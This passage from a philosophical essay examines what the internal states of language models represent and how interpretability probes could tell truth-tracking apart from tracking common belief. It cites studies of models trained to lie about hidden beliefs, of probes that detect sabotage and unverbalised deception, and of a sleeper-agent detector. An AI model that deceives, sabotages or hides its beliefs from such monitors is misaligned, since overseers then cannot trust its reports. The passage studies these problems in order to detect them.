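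These tests use lies that the researchers requested. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and used the models' written reasoning to check those beliefs. Activation-based detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies came from prompts, but they all did much worse on the trained liars. A judge that read the written reasoning was 82% accurate with honest and dishonest cases weighted equally, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

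*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic. It trains probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 task families and reports that they can detect sabotage and even deception that a model never puts into words. More varied data should rule out more rival interpretations of what a state represents. But the labels mark *knowing* falsehoods, so whoever assigns them needs some independent way to tell what a model knows.

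### What a state was trained to do

Ruth Millikan and others developed teleosemantics to explain, in terms of biological function, why a state represents one thing rather than another. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had descendants, so only the pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, on this theory, a state that exists because it helped earlier systems deal with horses represents horses, and it malfunctions when a cow triggers it at night.

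Fred Dretske's version applies to individual learning. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske held that a state represents what it carried information about towards the end of the period in which the subject was learning to use it. If that was horses, a cow that causes the state later can cause a mistake. Fodor objected that a cow at night would also have caused the state during the learning period if there had been one, so the state only ever carried the information "horse or cow at night". Theories that stress selection have a better answer, because they base content on the cases that explain why the state survived. Shea's requirement that content help to explain success also favours "horse", because adding "or cow at night" does nothing to explain success with horses.

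We can often check this in neural networks, because researchers know the training objective and may have the data. Suppose the classifier containing the horse unit was trained on some images of cows at night, labeled "cow". Whenever the unit turned on for one of these images, training adjusted the weights to reduce that response. The unit persisted despite those activations, which gives us a reason to count them as mistakes. We would not have this reason if the images had been labeled "horse".

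For language models, the answer depends on the stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word. Suppose people write "are" after "The key to the cabinets" 10% of the time. The model's average loss, if it gives "are" a probability of q and "is" the rest, is

−0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q),

and this is lowest when q = 0.1. Training thus favours a model that reproduces the mistake exactly as often as people make it. The same goes for facts. If 70% of the sentences about some matter repeat a misconception, the best prediction gives the misconception 70%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that this stage puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth.

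In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and was selected because carrying the information was useful. Prediction can meet the second requirement indirectly, where the text depends closely on some structure behind it. A network that predicts legal moves must track the board, so training selects states that do so. For most subjects, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and accurate. States that help produce accurate answers persist through this stage because of the information they carry, so whether they perform this function depends on how the world is.

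Williams's example, in which Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and few people know, raises a difficulty for this argument. Human raters reward answers they *believe* are true. If they haven't heard about the move, they will reward "Warsaw", and the states behind that answer may have the function of tracking what raters accept. Marks and Tegmark couldn't rule out the same alternative, that the states track common belief rather than truth. A defender can reply that raters who look things up approve of an answer largely because it is true, so truth explains most of the approval. This seems plausible for capitals, but less so for questions on which the raters tended to share a mistake or couldn't check the answer.

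On this view, a probe can find the state and show what it currently correlates with, but not why training kept it. To learn why, researchers need earlier versions of the network, the training data or, best of all, networks retrained on altered data. Ying and colleagues provide a little evidence. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before fine-tuning and 0.62 afterwards, so fine-tuning made the model's representations of the two less alike. We don't know which of the things fine-tuning rewarded caused this.

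### Whether text can connect a model to the world

One objection to this is that a model trained only on text can't represent anything but text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts without ever having encountered a coconut, and most people feel that it has no idea what the message is about.

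Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that indirect links are common. People learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and other people's testimony, and text bears traces of the world because its writers live in it. Williams has some doubts about accounts that depend on such links. People often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is near the writer. This is a problem if representing coconuts requires information about when one is present, but less of a problem for general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, because these don't depend on what the writer can see.

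Adding a camera or a robot body wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with image input may represent only patterns of pixels if it has the wrong learning history, and that a language model doesn't refer to more things just because engineers attach it to a separately controlled robot. They think the case is stronger for recent systems that learn from images, body positions and actions together, because this training selects some states for helping actions succeed.

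### Bad predictions as the standard of error

A commenter on the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier* dialogue argues that we need only look at the predictions a state leads to, rather than its function, to tell whether it is wrong. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when they point a torch at it, and they are wrong if they see a cow. If they had expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" might be an accurate description of what the state means. We can also be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet, though the difference may never have mattered to anyone's survival.

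A practical advantage of this proposal is that we can test a network's predictions without knowing its history. It also avoids an awkward consequence of teleosemantics. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of a man. If content depends on history, the copy's thoughts are about nothing, although he would behave just like the original. It would also follow that if a random process produced a network with the same weights as a trained language model, only the trained model would represent anything, even though both would give identical outputs to every prompt.

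The weakness of the proposal is that a prediction has content too. We know what the person at the window predicts because we already understand their expectations. An image classifier has no torch to check with, and a language model's only explicit predictions are about words. If only those count, "Warsaw" is a good prediction, and the model's states can be wrong about text but not about Poland. To find errors about Poland, we would need to find internal states that predict something else, and then say what those states represent. The standard works better for a model that acts. Suppose an agent writes a program, runs it and gets an error message that its earlier states had led it to treat as very unlikely. That failure doesn't depend on our interpretation of the agent's words in the same way.

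By this standard, a probe is useful when its output predicts the network's later behaviour, including its mistakes, even if the probe matches the labels less often as a result.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is a fact of the kind these theories are meant to identify. On her deflationary view, the scientific core of a computational explanation is a description of the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Saying that the mechanism represents edges, horses or plural subjects is a gloss on this description. The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain, and the best gloss depends partly on our purposes.

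In the opening example, the core explanation is that an activation's position along one direction raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by a certain amount. "Represents a plural subject" is a good gloss for explaining why the model usually gets agreement right, but "represents a plural subject or a nearby plural noun" is better for predicting where it will go wrong. On Egan's view, we don't have to choose one gloss for every purpose, and a state counts as mistaken only relative to the task we use to describe it.

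This view suits much of what engineers do with probes. A probe needs only to predict what the network will do and to help people control it. The detector for sleeper agents can make such predictions without any theory of content, and researchers can choose the label that is most useful for monitoring. The view is also compatible with a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière raise, that a network's contents may match no human concept. The deflationist would say that our glosses fit such a network loosely and we should use them only as far as they help.

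Someone who wants to know whether a model is *really* lying will find this unsatisfying, because it seems to make the answer depend on the questioner's interests. The deflationist can reply that a gloss still has to fit the facts. No purpose would justify glossing the number direction as "the subject is French", because the direction doesn't vary with whether the subject is French or affect anything related to that.

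The choice between "true" and "what people say" is harder to settle by convenience. The two glosses work equally well for the locations of cities, but they predict different results on questions that most people get wrong. A deflationist who wants to use the probe on such questions needs data that distinguish the two glosses, and so does a follower of Millikan. The follower of Millikan must also ask which one training selected for.
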